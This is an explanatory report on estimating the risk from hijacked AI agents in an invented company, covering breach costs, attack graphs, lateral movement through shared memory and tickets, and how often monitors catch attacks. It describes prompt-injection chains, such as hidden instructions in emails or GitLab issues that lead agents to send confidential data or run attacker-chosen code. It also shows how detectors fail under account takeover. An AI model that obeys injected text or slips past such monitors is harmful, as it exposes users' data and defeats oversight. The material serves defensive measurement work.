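With a slope of 0.76, a tenfold increase in records is associated with only about 5.7 times the loss. If losses grew in proportion to records, the slope would be 1. The standard error of the slope is 0.07, so the difference from 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

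Jacobs's new formula isn't much better at predicting losses, though. On average it misses the true loss by $2.4 million, compared with about $2.7 million for the flat price. It explains 51 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, which isn't comparable with the 13 and 2 per cent for losses in dollars. His analysis is good evidence against a flat price, but it also suggests that no formula based on records alone will work well.

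The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of publicly reported incidents. It found that a flat price per record overestimated losses by a total of $1.7 trillion, and it recommends using the number of records to estimate the probability of a large loss instead. A breach of 1,000 records had a 6 per cent chance of costing more than $10 million, and a breach of 100 million records had a better than 50 per cent chance. A loss of that size was therefore only a little over eight times as likely with 100,000 times as many records.

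Ponemon intends the price only for breaches of moderate size. The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tests the 2025 price within that range and still finds about a 74 per cent chance that it is wrong by 100 per cent or more, and a 37 per cent chance that it is wrong by a factor of ten. Some of this error may come from comparing different kinds of loss, because Cyentia's data mostly contain direct costs that appear in public records, while Ponemon's figures include lost business. Jacobs avoids this mismatch by using Ponemon's own losses.

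The latest edition of the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) repeats that larger breaches generally cost more, "but not linearly", and relies on earlier editions for the evidence. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, but the mean was $14 million because a few enormous losses pull it far above what a typical victim loses.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the average cost of a breach as $4.99 million, up 12 per cent in a year. According to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026), Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security and business leaders at 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM sponsored and analysed the research.

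The average cost of a data breach in India rose by 15.9 per cent in rupees, while the average number of records rose by only about 3 per cent, according to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026). IBM attributes the rise in cost to lost business and to the cost of detecting and escalating breaches, neither of which has to grow with the number of records.

Insurance claims suggest much lower typical losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses American claims and finds a median loss of $83,000 among those with a payout or a reserve. Only the top 2.5 per cent of these exceeded $5 million, and IBM's average breach would be close to that top group. The two samples aren't directly comparable, since Verizon's includes many small businesses and counts only insurable losses. Verizon says only that its own average is in the seven-figure range, deliberately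 withholding the exact number so that it doesn't circulate as the typical cost.

None of these figures comes specifically from hijacked agents, and data on the losses they cause may be scarce for some time. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) says the insurer observed no losses from prompt injection or other AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026. For the invented company, the most defensible statement is that 3,000 records left, with any secrets and the number of records containing bank details listed separately. If managers need a dollar amount, the team can simulate a range of losses and give the probability that they exceed a stated sum.

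## How far an attacker can move from the first foothold

An attacker who controls the invented company's support agent can reach the payment ledger only by also steering the billing agent, and the attempt might fail. To estimate how far lateral movement is likely to go, the security team needs a map of the possible steps and the probability that each one succeeds.

### Attack graphs

The standard map of an attacker's possible moves is an attack graph. Its nodes are components or stages of an attack, and its edges are the steps an attacker could take between them. Other researchers had already drawn attacks as graphs when Phillips and Swiler proposed an early version in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). Their system generates the graph automatically from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and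 equipment.

Each node in their graph records which machines the attacker has reached, with what user rights, and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge is a single action by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as an employee who runs an infected program. An AI agent that obeys an injected instruction is also an unwitting assistant.

Each edge has a weight, which can be the probability of success, the time needed or the cost to the attacker. If the steps succeed independently, the probability of a whole path is the product of its edges' probabilities. Replacing each probability p with −ln p turns this product into a sum, so a shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path. Because the weights are estimates, Phillips and Swiler recommend looking at all the near-best paths together.

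Graphs of this kind can become enormous. Twenty machines, each either compromised or not, have more than a million possible combinations, and Phillips and Swiler warn that giving every combination a node is impossible even for small systems. The MulVAL program (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) instead stores the network's configuration as a list of facts and works out everything that follows from them under general rules about attacks. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) explains one such rule: an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a service with a suitable flaw and the attacker can reach that service over the network. As a network grows, the number of paths can increase exponentially, but the number of dependencies between pairs of steps increases only with the square of the network's size. Once it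 has the configuration data, MulVAL can analyse thousands of machines in seconds.

A team could write similar rules for agents. For example, an attacker who steers agent A can influence agent B if A can write to a store that B reads.

Fast methods like these usually assume that an attacker never loses anything they gain. This assumption is often reasonable for a stolen administrator account, but less so for an agent, which may drop the attacker's instructions when its session ends. The graph would still include everything the attacker could reach at some point, but it could overstate how much they control at any one time.

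In 2008 Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, added rules for combining probabilities across a whole graph. If a step with success probability p needs two conditions, which hold with probabilities P₁ and P₂, then

probability of the step = p × P₁ × P₂.

If either of two steps is enough to reach a component, then

probability of reaching it = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂.

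In an example from Wang, Islam and colleagues, an attacker can get into a file server in two ways. One is to exploit a file-transfer flaw (probability 0.8) and then log in remotely (0.9), which has a combined probability of 0.72. The other is a harder attack on the server's secure login service, with a probability of 0.1. The probability that at least one of these works is 0.748. The probability of following the graph to full control of a database server is only 0.087, mainly because the last step has a probability of 0.1. The researchers interpret this figure as the share of attackers who would get that far.

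Both rules assume that the steps are independent. An attacker can loop back to a machine they already control, so the metric counts only their first arrival at each machine.

### The edges that agents add

Many of the steps an attacker can take through an ordinary network rely on software flaws or stolen passwords. Agents add steps that work through text, because one agent's output can be another agent's instructions. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, lists writable memory and poorly authenticated messages between agents among the conditions that attackers exploit.

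In the invented company, one of these edges is shared memory: the support agent writes notes that the billing agent reads. The memory store should have its own node in the graph. If ten agents all read and write one store, the graph then needs only 20 edges, one into the store and one out of it for each agent, instead of 90 edges directly between agents. The team can also model attacks that start at the store, such as when someone steals the password to the memory database.

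Delegation adds an edge wherever one agent gives another a task. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Aider, a coding assistant in which one model plans changes and a second model edits the code. The paper's auditing program found a setting that turned off the check on the first model's output before the second model acted on it. An attacker who could influence the plan might therefore influence the edits.

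Tool output adds an edge when a second agent reads what the first agent's tool returned. Suppose the support agent's email tool retrieves a message with hidden instructions, and the agent copies the message into a ticket. The billing agent has no access to the inbox, but it reads the ticket. The attacker doesn't need to take over the support agent, which might copy the message while doing its job properly.

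### Safe skills that combine into unsafe chains

Edges can also appear inside a single agent. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Marketplaces check each skill separately before offering it for download. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether skills that pass these checks can be dangerous together.

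One example combines two skills that contain nothing malicious. The first reads issues on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and the second installs and runs software projects. An attacker posts a public issue containing instructions. The agent reads the issue with the first skill, then uses the second to run the project the attacker chose.

Their program, KnotScryer, summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect. It draws an edge from one skill's output to another's input only if four conditions hold:

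- The second skill can use the type of data that the first produces.
- The agent can see the first skill's output.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input.
- The skills' own files contain evidence that the agent can do both.

KnotScryer then searches for paths that carry private data or untrusted content to a forbidden operation, such as sending data out, running a command or writing to memory. It discards any path that passes through a cleaning step or an explicit authorisation. Finally, it traces a marker along each remaining path to confirm that data would get through, and a language model judges whether a single plausible task could connect the steps.

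Li and colleagues applied this to 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had labelled clean, and found 612 unsafe chains. They tested all of them in an isolated laboratory, using three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) with three models each. On average, 79.2 per cent of the chains worked. The rate ranged from 51.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on the OpenClaw framework to 96.9 per cent for the same model on OpenCode, so the framework can greatly affect the result. OpenClaw passes some skill calls through a gateway that the other frameworks lack.

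In a separate test, an agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever needed attention. In response to a phishing email, the agent sent confidential contract amounts to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send the data.

Checking skills individually would have missed some of these chains completely. A commercial scanner from Cisco rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains. It flagged at least one skill in another 522, but a warning about one skill doesn't reveal the chain. Its labels were incomplete for the remaining six.

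KnotScryer probably misses many more chains than it finds. Li and colleagues compared it on 1,062 popular skills with a cruder method that pairs skills by broad risk labels. KnotScryer found 13 chains, all of which worked on at least one framework. The cruder method produced 829,462 pairs. The researchers tested a random sample of 500 of these pairs with the model GLM-5.1, and 204 worked on the Hermes framework but only 8 on OpenCode. The paper treats the number of missed chains as unknowable, but even the OpenCode rate would mean about 13,000 working pairs in total. KnotScryer also ignores influence through shared files and other outside state, so it would not find the memory route in the invented company.

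### Calculating reach

Suppose the invented company's team has estimated these probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Support agent to customer database | 0.9 |
| Support agent to memory store | 0.5 |
| Support agent to tickets | 0.6 |
| Memory store to billing agent | 0.4 |
| Tickets to billing agent | 0.3 |
| Billing agent to payment ledger | 0.8 |

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once the attacker controls the component where that step starts. For the memory store and the tickets, control means that the attacker's text is in them.

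The simplest measure adds up the weights of everything the attacker could reach:

total reach = sum of w(v) over all reachable components v,

where w(v) is the number of points assigned to component v. From the support agent this gives the full 100 points. It measures the potential blast radius, but it treats a near-certain step and a very unlikely one alike.

Expected reach takes the probabilities into account:

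expected reach = sum of w(v) × P(v),

where P(v) is the probability that the attacker compromises component v. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, use both sums for stolen credentials. In their model some credentials derive from others, and an attacker who steals one also gets everything derived from it. P(v) is then the probability that the attacker steals at least one credential that gives access to v.

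The attacker reaches the billing agent through the memory store with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and through the tickets with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If these routes are independent,

P(billing agent) = 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.344

P(ledger) = 0.344 × 0.8 = 0.275

expected reach = 30 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.344 + 50 × 0.275 = 48.9 points.

Adding the five probabilities without the weights gives the expected number of further components compromised, which is about 2.6 out of 5.

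Taipale and Lainio also use a simpler score that adds the probabilities and ignores any overlap. For the billing agent, this would give 0.38 instead of 0.344. The simpler score is never lower than the exact one, regardless of how the events depend on each other, and the two are almost equal when the probabilities are small.

The worst foothold depends on which measure the team uses:

| Foothold | Total reach | Expected reach |
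|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 100 | 48.9 |
| Tickets | 70 | 21.5 |
| Billing agent | 65 | 55.0 |
| Memory store | 65 | 22.0 |
| Payment ledger | 50 | 50.0 |
| Customer database | 30 | 30.0 |

The support agent has the largest total reach, but the billing agent has the largest expected reach because it is only one step from the ledger. Neither column includes the chance that an attacker gains the foothold. Anyone can email the support agent, so it may still deserve attention first.

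### The Blast-Radius Estimate

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, propose a single figure for a whole network. They build a matrix in which the entry P(i, j) is the probability that an attacker who starts at machine i compromises machine j within a set number of hops. For a network of n machines, the Blast-Radius Estimate is the mean of all the entries:

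BRE = (sum of all P(i, j)) ÷ n² × 100%.

The entries on the diagonal are all 1, because an attacker who starts at a machine has already compromised it. Six unconnected machines therefore score 6 ÷ 36, or 16.7 per cent, even though no lateral movement is possible. This is the correct average share of the network that the attacker controls, one machine in six. But counting the starting machine makes networks of different sizes hard to compare, because ten unconnected machines score 10 per cent and a single machine scores 100 per cent.

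With the probabilities above for every hop, the matrix for the invented company's six components has a mean of 29.7 per cent, and the diagonal contributes more than half of that. Adding a seventh machine with no connections would lower the mean to 23.8 per cent without making anything safer.

Tyagi and Murugesan's companion measure leaves out the diagonal, so isolated machines score zero. It measures movement better, though adding isolated machines lowers its score too. Both measures weight every starting point and target equally, so the memory store counts as much as the ledger.

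The way Tyagi and Murugesan calculate the matrix causes larger errors. They treat the first hop as certain wherever a connection exists, and apply probabilities only from the second hop. Their second example breaks this rule by multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 to get a 2 per cent chance that an attacker on a workstation reaches a database. If the first hop were certain, the chance would be 20 per cent.

The calculation also counts the same route repeatedly. In the three-machine example, the only route from the web server to the database runs through the application server, and it has a probability of 0.3 at two hops. Allowing a third hop adds no new route, but each round combines the previous result with a new calculation of the same route, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. With enough rounds, the probability approaches 1 for every target the attacker has some chance of reaching, and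 the matrix then shows only which machines are connected. Combining each new calculation with the first-hop matrix instead of the previous result keeps the probability at 0.3 in this example.

### When steps depend on each other

The billing agent's figure of 0.344 is based on the assumption that success through the memory store is independent of success through the tickets. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.38. It is 0.20 if every attack that works through the tickets would also have worked through the memory store, because the tickets then add nothing to the attacker's chance of success. It is 0.38, the sum of the two routes' probabilities, if the routes never succeed on the same occasion.

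The database and the tickets contribute 30 points to expected reach in either case. The billing agent contributes its own 15 points and, with probability 0.8, the ledger's 50, so

expected reach = 30 + 55 × P(billing agent).

The result lies between 41.0 and 50.9 points. For routes that may be correlated, Tyagi and Murugesan suggest using the probability of the single best route, which gives 41.0 here. That is a sensible minimum, but 50.9 is the better choice for a team that needs a cautious estimate.

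Attacks on agents that run on the same model are probably not independent, because wording that hijacks one agent may well hijack another. In code injection attacks on DB-GPT, the success rate was 68 per cent with one model and 16 per cent with another. A team that averaged these to 42 per cent and assumed independence would estimate a 17.6 per cent chance of hijacking both agents in a two-agent chain. If both agents run on the same model, and it is equally likely to be either of these models, the chance is 24.4 per cent.

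Testing with the model the company uses removes this error, but not the dependence that comes from the attacker's wording, which can work well or badly across the whole chain.

This also affects the steps within a route. The range from 0.20 to 0.38 is valid only if the team measured each step after the previous one had succeeded. Suppose it instead tested the agents separately, and found that the support agent stores a malicious note in 50 per cent of trials and the billing agent obeys such a note in 40 per cent. If every wording that works on the billing agent also works on the support agent, the memory route succeeds with probability 0.4, not 0.20. If the same is true of the ticket route, and every wording that succeeds through tickets also succeeds through memory, the billing agent's overall probability is 0.4. Expected reach is then 52.0 points, above the supposed maximum.

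When agents share a model, a long attack chain can be more likely to succeed than the product of its steps' separate success rates, and a second route can be less useful to the attacker. The team can measure the first effect by running the chain in order and testing the billing agent with notes that a hijacked support agent wrote.

Li and colleagues' results allow a partial check on whether an attack chain's success on one framework depends on its success on another. If the successes were independent, the share of chains that worked on all three frameworks would equal the product of the three separate success rates. With GLM-5.1, the observed share was 62.6 per cent and the product was 61.5. The corresponding figures were 35.6 and 40.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 38.2 and 41.0 with GPT-5.5. Using the same model therefore did not make chains succeed or fail on the frameworks together, which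 is some evidence against strong dependence. But the comparison is between separate runs of the same chain on different software, so it doesn't test whether an attacker who has persuaded one agent is more likely to persuade the next.

If the memory store and the ticket system accept the same token, an attacker who steals it can write to both, so the team should treat the theft as one event rather than two independent compromises.

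### Where the probabilities come from

Phillips and Swiler suggested estimating the probability of each attack step by asking experts, using data on how often attacks occur, and running experiments. Singhal and Ou take some of their probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. They convert its rating of attack complexity into a probability of 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. An attack that needs a high-complexity step and then a medium one has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

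These values are conventions. The ratings rank attacks by difficulty, but they are not evidence that a low-complexity attack succeeds nine times in ten. For human behaviour, such as the chance that an employee visits a malicious website, Singhal and Ou propose giving the system's administrator a questionnaire. Taipale and Lainio say that their model does not estimate probabilities and that users must supply them as assumptions.

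Experiments are more practical for agents than they were for the networks of 1998, because a team can run the same attack on a test copy hundreds of times. Lv and colleagues' program proposed an average of 14 attack paths for each of five coding agents and then tried to carry them out. About 63 per cent led to a confirmed vulnerability. The failed paths may still be possible with a different attack, so a team should give them a low probability in the graph instead of deleting them.

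Small experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. If the billing agent obeys 8 false notes in 20 trials, the estimated probability that it obeys one is 0.4, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.61. In the invented company, that uncertainty about a single edge means expected reach could be anywhere from about 45 to 54 points, a range nearly as wide as the one caused by uncertainty about dependence between the routes. With 200 trials at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 0.33 to 0.47.

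The definition of an edge probability also has to include how many attempts the attacker gets. Li and colleagues tried each chain up to twice and counted it as working if either attempt succeeded. They describe their rates as lower bounds, which is right for whether a chain can ever work, but the rates are too high as estimates of the probability that one attempt succeeds. If all the chains were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a 79.2 per cent success rate over two attempts would mean about 54 per cent for each attempt.

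A single-attempt success rate understates what a patient attacker can do. A step that succeeds 40 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The email to the support agent is easy to send again, so the team should assume as many attempts as it expects to go unnoticed.

### How many hops to count

In a large system almost everything may be connected to everything else through enough steps, so some measures stop after a fixed number of hops. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use a limit of three. Their system, GuardedAct, takes repairs that a language model proposes for a failing online service and tries them in a simulated copy first. It calculates a proposed repair's blast radius as

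B = sum of w(s) × p(s) over all services s within three hops,

where w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the proportion of the simulated time for which the repair degrades it. The formula has the same structure as expected reach.

Cai and colleagues set the limit at three hops because, in a pilot study, effects beyond that distance made up less than 2 per cent of the total degradation. This is a good way to choose a limit, but the number may not apply to other systems, because they evaluated GuardedAct on one test application with five types of fault. GuardedAct also deals with accidental side effects, which may fade with distance, whereas an attacker may head for the most valuable component, however many steps away it is.

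In the invented company, expected reach from the support agent is 30.0 points after one hop, 35.2 after two and 48.9 after three. A two-hop limit would leave out the ledger and understate the total by 28 per cent. Three hops are enough here only because no route in the graph is longer than that.

A team can justify a limit on the number of hops it counts without calculating the whole graph. It can find the most that the uncounted part could add to expected reach by multiplying the probability that the attacker reaches the last counted hop by the total weight of everything beyond it. After two hops in the invented company, that is 0.344 × 50 = 17.2 points, which is too much to ignore. In a larger system, the team could stop once this figure fell below, say, one point. If the team doesn't trust the independence assumption, it should use the upper figure of 0.38, which raises the maximum to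 19 points.

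## How likely the attack is to be detected, and when

Defenders get several chances to notice an attack on the invented company, but noticing it after the customer data has left does not protect that data. A detection estimate should therefore state who must notice the attack, before which step, and what they do in response. For the support agent, a suitable definition of detection is that the analyst on duty recognises the attack and suspends the agent before any customer data leaves.

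A logged event is an entry in a record, such as a database query with the time and the identity that made it. An alert is a message that a program sends when an event breaks a rule or looks unusual. An alert limits the damage only if a person or an automatic control acts on it, so

chance of action in time = P(logged) × P(alert, if logged) × P(action in time, if alert).

If the company logs every database query, a bulk query raises an alert half the time, and an analyst acts in time on 40 per cent of those alerts, the team could report a detection rate of 100, 50 or 20 per cent for the same step. Only the 20 per cent figure meets the definition of detection, because it counts only the queries an analyst acts on in time.

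The team also has to decide when to start measuring the time to detection. *CoDeL* (2026) defines attack latency as the number of turns between the moment the agent can read the malicious text and its first departure from the task. A monitor that watches only the agent's actions cannot detect the attack during that time. The delay can be long when the text is stored in memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, found that 31 of 34 attacks on memory or retrieval stores took effect only when an agent later retrieved the planted entry. It is best to record both when the text arrived and when the agent first acted on it.

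### From single steps to the whole chain

In one version of the attack, an email makes the support agent query the database and send records out, and the billing agent then issues a refund. The team has estimated the chance that someone notices each step and acts before the next one begins (or, for the refund, before the money leaves the bank):

| Step | Chance of noticing this step | Chance of having noticed the chain by now |
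|---|---|---|
| Support agent reads the injected email | 0.10 | 10% |
| Support agent queries the database | 0.20 | 28% |
| Support agent sends the data out | 0.05 | 32% |
| Billing agent issues the refund | 0.30 | 52% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of missing each step. If dᵢ is the chance of noticing step i after missing all the earlier ones, then

chance of detection by step k = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₖ).

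The probability of detecting the attack in at least one of its four steps is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.52. The probability of detecting it in the first two steps, before the data leaves, is only 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

A team that looks only at the total chance of detection may improve the wrong alert. Doubling the chance of noticing the refund, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the total to 73 per cent, but the chance of stopping the attack before the data leaves stays at 28 per cent. Doubling the chance of noticing the database query raises the total to only 64 per cent, but it raises the chance of stopping the attack before the data leaves to 46 per cent.

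The formula is exact if the team measures each step in runs where the earlier steps went unnoticed. If it measures the steps separately, it has to assume that the alerts are independent, and they often aren't. For example, all four alerts might depend on one log that reaches the monitoring system in only 30 per cent of attacks, and someone might always notice the refund when the log arrives. The earlier alerts would then catch only attacks that the refund alert would also catch, so the total chance of detection would be 30 per cent instead of 52. The chance of noticing the attack before the data leaves could be as low as 20 per cent, the figure for the database query alone.

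### Estimating the chances

Repeated red-team runs are the most direct way to estimate how likely an attack is to be detected, and when, because they test the analysts as well as the software. Testers run the attack chain without telling the system's usual monitoring staff when. For each step, they record whether it was logged, whether it raised an alert, and when anyone acted. Analysts who know a test is under way will probably look harder, which makes the estimated chance of detection too high.

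Replaying stored records of known attacks through a detector is cheaper and allows thousands of trials. However, it measures only alerts, not how staff respond to them, and the stored attacks may come from an agent that the company no longer uses. Past incidents show how staff responded to real attackers, but they exclude attacks that nobody noticed, so they also tend to overstate the detection rate.

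Detection rates estimated from a small number of runs are also imprecise. If the true chance of detection is p, the chance of no detections in 20 runs is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.14. A team that detects nothing in 20 runs can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 14 per cent. If staff notice a step 5 per cent of the time, there is about a 36 per cent chance that they will miss it in all 20 runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need 299 runs without a detection.

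Twenty runs of the whole chain are also too few to settle the question about the shared log. If staff notice the chain in 10 of them, the 95 per cent interval is about 30 to 70 per cent. That includes both the 52 per cent expected if alerts are independent and, just barely, the 30 per cent expected if they fail together. If staff notice the chain in 52 of 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 42 to 62 per cent, which excludes 30 per cent.

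### Auditing tool calls

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured how often a program could flag a hijacked agent's calls before they ran. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the task needs, limits on their arguments, and sometimes the order in which to call them. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in a median of 5.7 microseconds. In one test, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

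Shavit replayed stored runs of an agent built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The runs come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. On the 76 tasks set aside for testing, the injected instructions succeeded in 45.7 per cent of attacked runs. Shavit's success rates with the audit in place convert to these detection rates:

| Version of the audit | Successful attacks flagged at the first harmful call | Ordinary calls flagged | Ordinary tasks flagged |
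|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools only | 79% | 10% | 16% |
| Permitted tools and argument limits, with lookups of the user's own data exempt | 91% | 10% | 25% |
| Full audit, including order | 96% | 25% | 40% |

The full audit catches the most attacks but raises a false alarm in two out of five ordinary tasks. Shavit had a second language model review the flagged calls. When lookups were exempt, the reviewer cleared 22 to 25 per cent of the remaining false alarms and none of the harmful calls. It took about 3.6 seconds per call.

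These rates describe an older agent and attackers who don't adapt to the audit. Shavit also ran a live test with a more recent model, GPT-5.2. The agent followed the injected instructions in none of the 20 runs, so there were no successful attacks to detect. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent. But the runs covered only ten tasks, with two attacks each, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

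In another test, Shavit joined benchmark tasks into longer artificial sessions and set each detector's threshold so that 5 per cent of ordinary calls raised an alarm. The audit caught 76 per cent of the hijacked calls, while detectors that looked for unusual behaviour caught 7 to 12 per cent.

### False alarms and base rates

A detector that catches 76 per cent of malicious calls and flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. If the invented company's agents make 10,000 calls a day and an attacker is behind 10 of them, the detector flags about 8 malicious calls and about 500 ordinary ones. Only about 1.5 per cent of the alerts are real. In general, if a is the share of calls that are malicious, T the share of malicious calls flagged and F the share of ordinary calls flagged, then

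share of alerts that are real = aT ÷ (aT + (1 − a)F).

At five minutes each, checking all 507 daily alerts would take about 42 hours of analysts' time. If the company's one analyst can check 100 alerts a day, picked at random, the chance that a malicious call raises an alert and the analyst sees it is 0.76 × 100 ÷ 507, or about 15 per cent. False alarms therefore reduce the detection rate once there are more alerts than the staff can check.

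Published evaluations tend to obscure this problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples, and that no evaluation varied that share.

The researchers then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent sessions. One detector used the tools called and simple features of the session, such as its length. Its AUROC was 0.879, meaning it rated a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one 87.9 per cent of the time (random guessing would score 0.5). But if 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of them would be for actual attacks.

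The share of alerts that are real also depends on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, 11.7 per cent of this detector's alerts would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect a figure closer to 3.9 per cent.

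A detector that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *DriftNet* (2026) reports a detector that flags only 2.9 per cent of hard negatives and has an F1 score of 0.983 (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). Because the code wasn't public, Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the detector from its design and trained it on AgentDrift. Their version reached an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. The other four detectors they trained on AgentDrift also fell to chance level on AgentDojo.

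A detector that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. At a 2 per cent attack rate, about 10 per cent of its alerts on AgentDojo would be real with Llama 3.3, and 32 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, only 5 per cent would be real with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A team should therefore measure the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates on its own agents' sessions, and estimate its own attack rate, before relying on any published figure.

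### Whether an alert can meet the deadline

Abbasi and colleagues score each session after it has finished, so their detection rates can't count towards the 28 per cent chance of stopping the attack before the data leaves. If the harmful step came in a later session, such a detector could still catch an earlier one that only planted a note.

Checks during the session take time. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that takes around 10 seconds per check, and recommends running it only on high-risk calls. The invented company's support agent makes 20 calls a minute, but would make fewer than five if it waited 10 seconds for a verdict on each. Checking only outgoing email would be more practical, but the team would then have to enter zero for this monitor's chance of detecting the database query.

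*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures whether attacks are detected before a set deadline. The malicious payload arrives in fragments, which come together only after the agents' final step. At the most permissive threshold, the detector flagged 99.1 per cent of unsafe runs, at a median of six steps after the first fragment appeared. An automatic stop could therefore prevent assembly. The paper presents this result as a trade-off, because a permissive threshold gives more lead time but also more false alarms. A median delay of six steps would be too late for the invented company, where the data leaves two steps after the agent reads the email.

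### Time to discovery in real intrusions

Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone discovers them. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and in cases of North Korean IT workers who had got jobs at the victim company. Mandiant attributes the overall increase largely to these two groups, so the increase doesn't show that defenders have become slower at finding the same kind of attack.

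Victim organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, heard of it from an outside party in 34 per cent, and heard of it from the attackers in 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, victims first learned of the attack from the attackers 44 per cent of the time. A ransom note ends the dwell time, but a team that wants to stop attacks before they do damage should count these cases as detection failures.

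These figures don't give the detection probabilities for the invented company. They cover only intrusions that were discovered and that Mandiant then investigated, so they don't show what share of all intrusions goes unnoticed. They are also mostly about ordinary networks, and Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. But they do show that taking days to discover an attack would be too slow for an agent like the support agent, which could email out the whole customer database in less than a day and a half.

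Missing logs can also make an intrusion seem shorter than it was. Intrusions with the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, while many companies keep logs for only 90 days. A team that dates the start of an intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry will underestimate how long the attacker was there.

### Valid credentials and behavioural baselines

Monitoring for unusual behaviour may miss an attacker who hijacks an AI support agent. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who use stolen login tokens and browser session cookies to enter companies' online services, and advises defenders to look for departures from normal behaviour. AWS similarly tells its customers to watch for legitimate actions in an illegitimate context, such as a normal request from the wrong account at the wrong time. Someone who steals a password operates the account themselves, whereas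 a hijacked agent still uses its own account and may be doing its usual work at its usual hour. A lookup of one customer's record creates the same database entry whether a customer or an attacker prompted it.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors with and without access to the text of tool calls, on a benchmark of 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Detectors that used only tool names, response lengths and a coded fingerprint of each call's arguments reached an AUROC of about 0.64. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised it above 0.89. Without that text, detection still appeared to reach 0.898 when the training and test sets shared tasks, because the detector could learn which tools belonged to which task. A team that tests a detector only on tasks it was trained on may therefore wrongly conclude that logging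 the content is unnecessary.

Comparing each call with the user's request avoids some of this difficulty, but only if the team can trust the request. In Shavit's simulated account takeovers, where the attacker writes the requests, the audit did no better than chance because the plan was based on those requests and authorised whatever the attacker asked for. A detector trained on each user's earlier sessions caught 24 per cent of the attacker's calls at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The support agent has a similar weakness because it takes its requests from emails that anyone can write. Shavit suggests basing the plan on a standing role instead, but the study did not test this.

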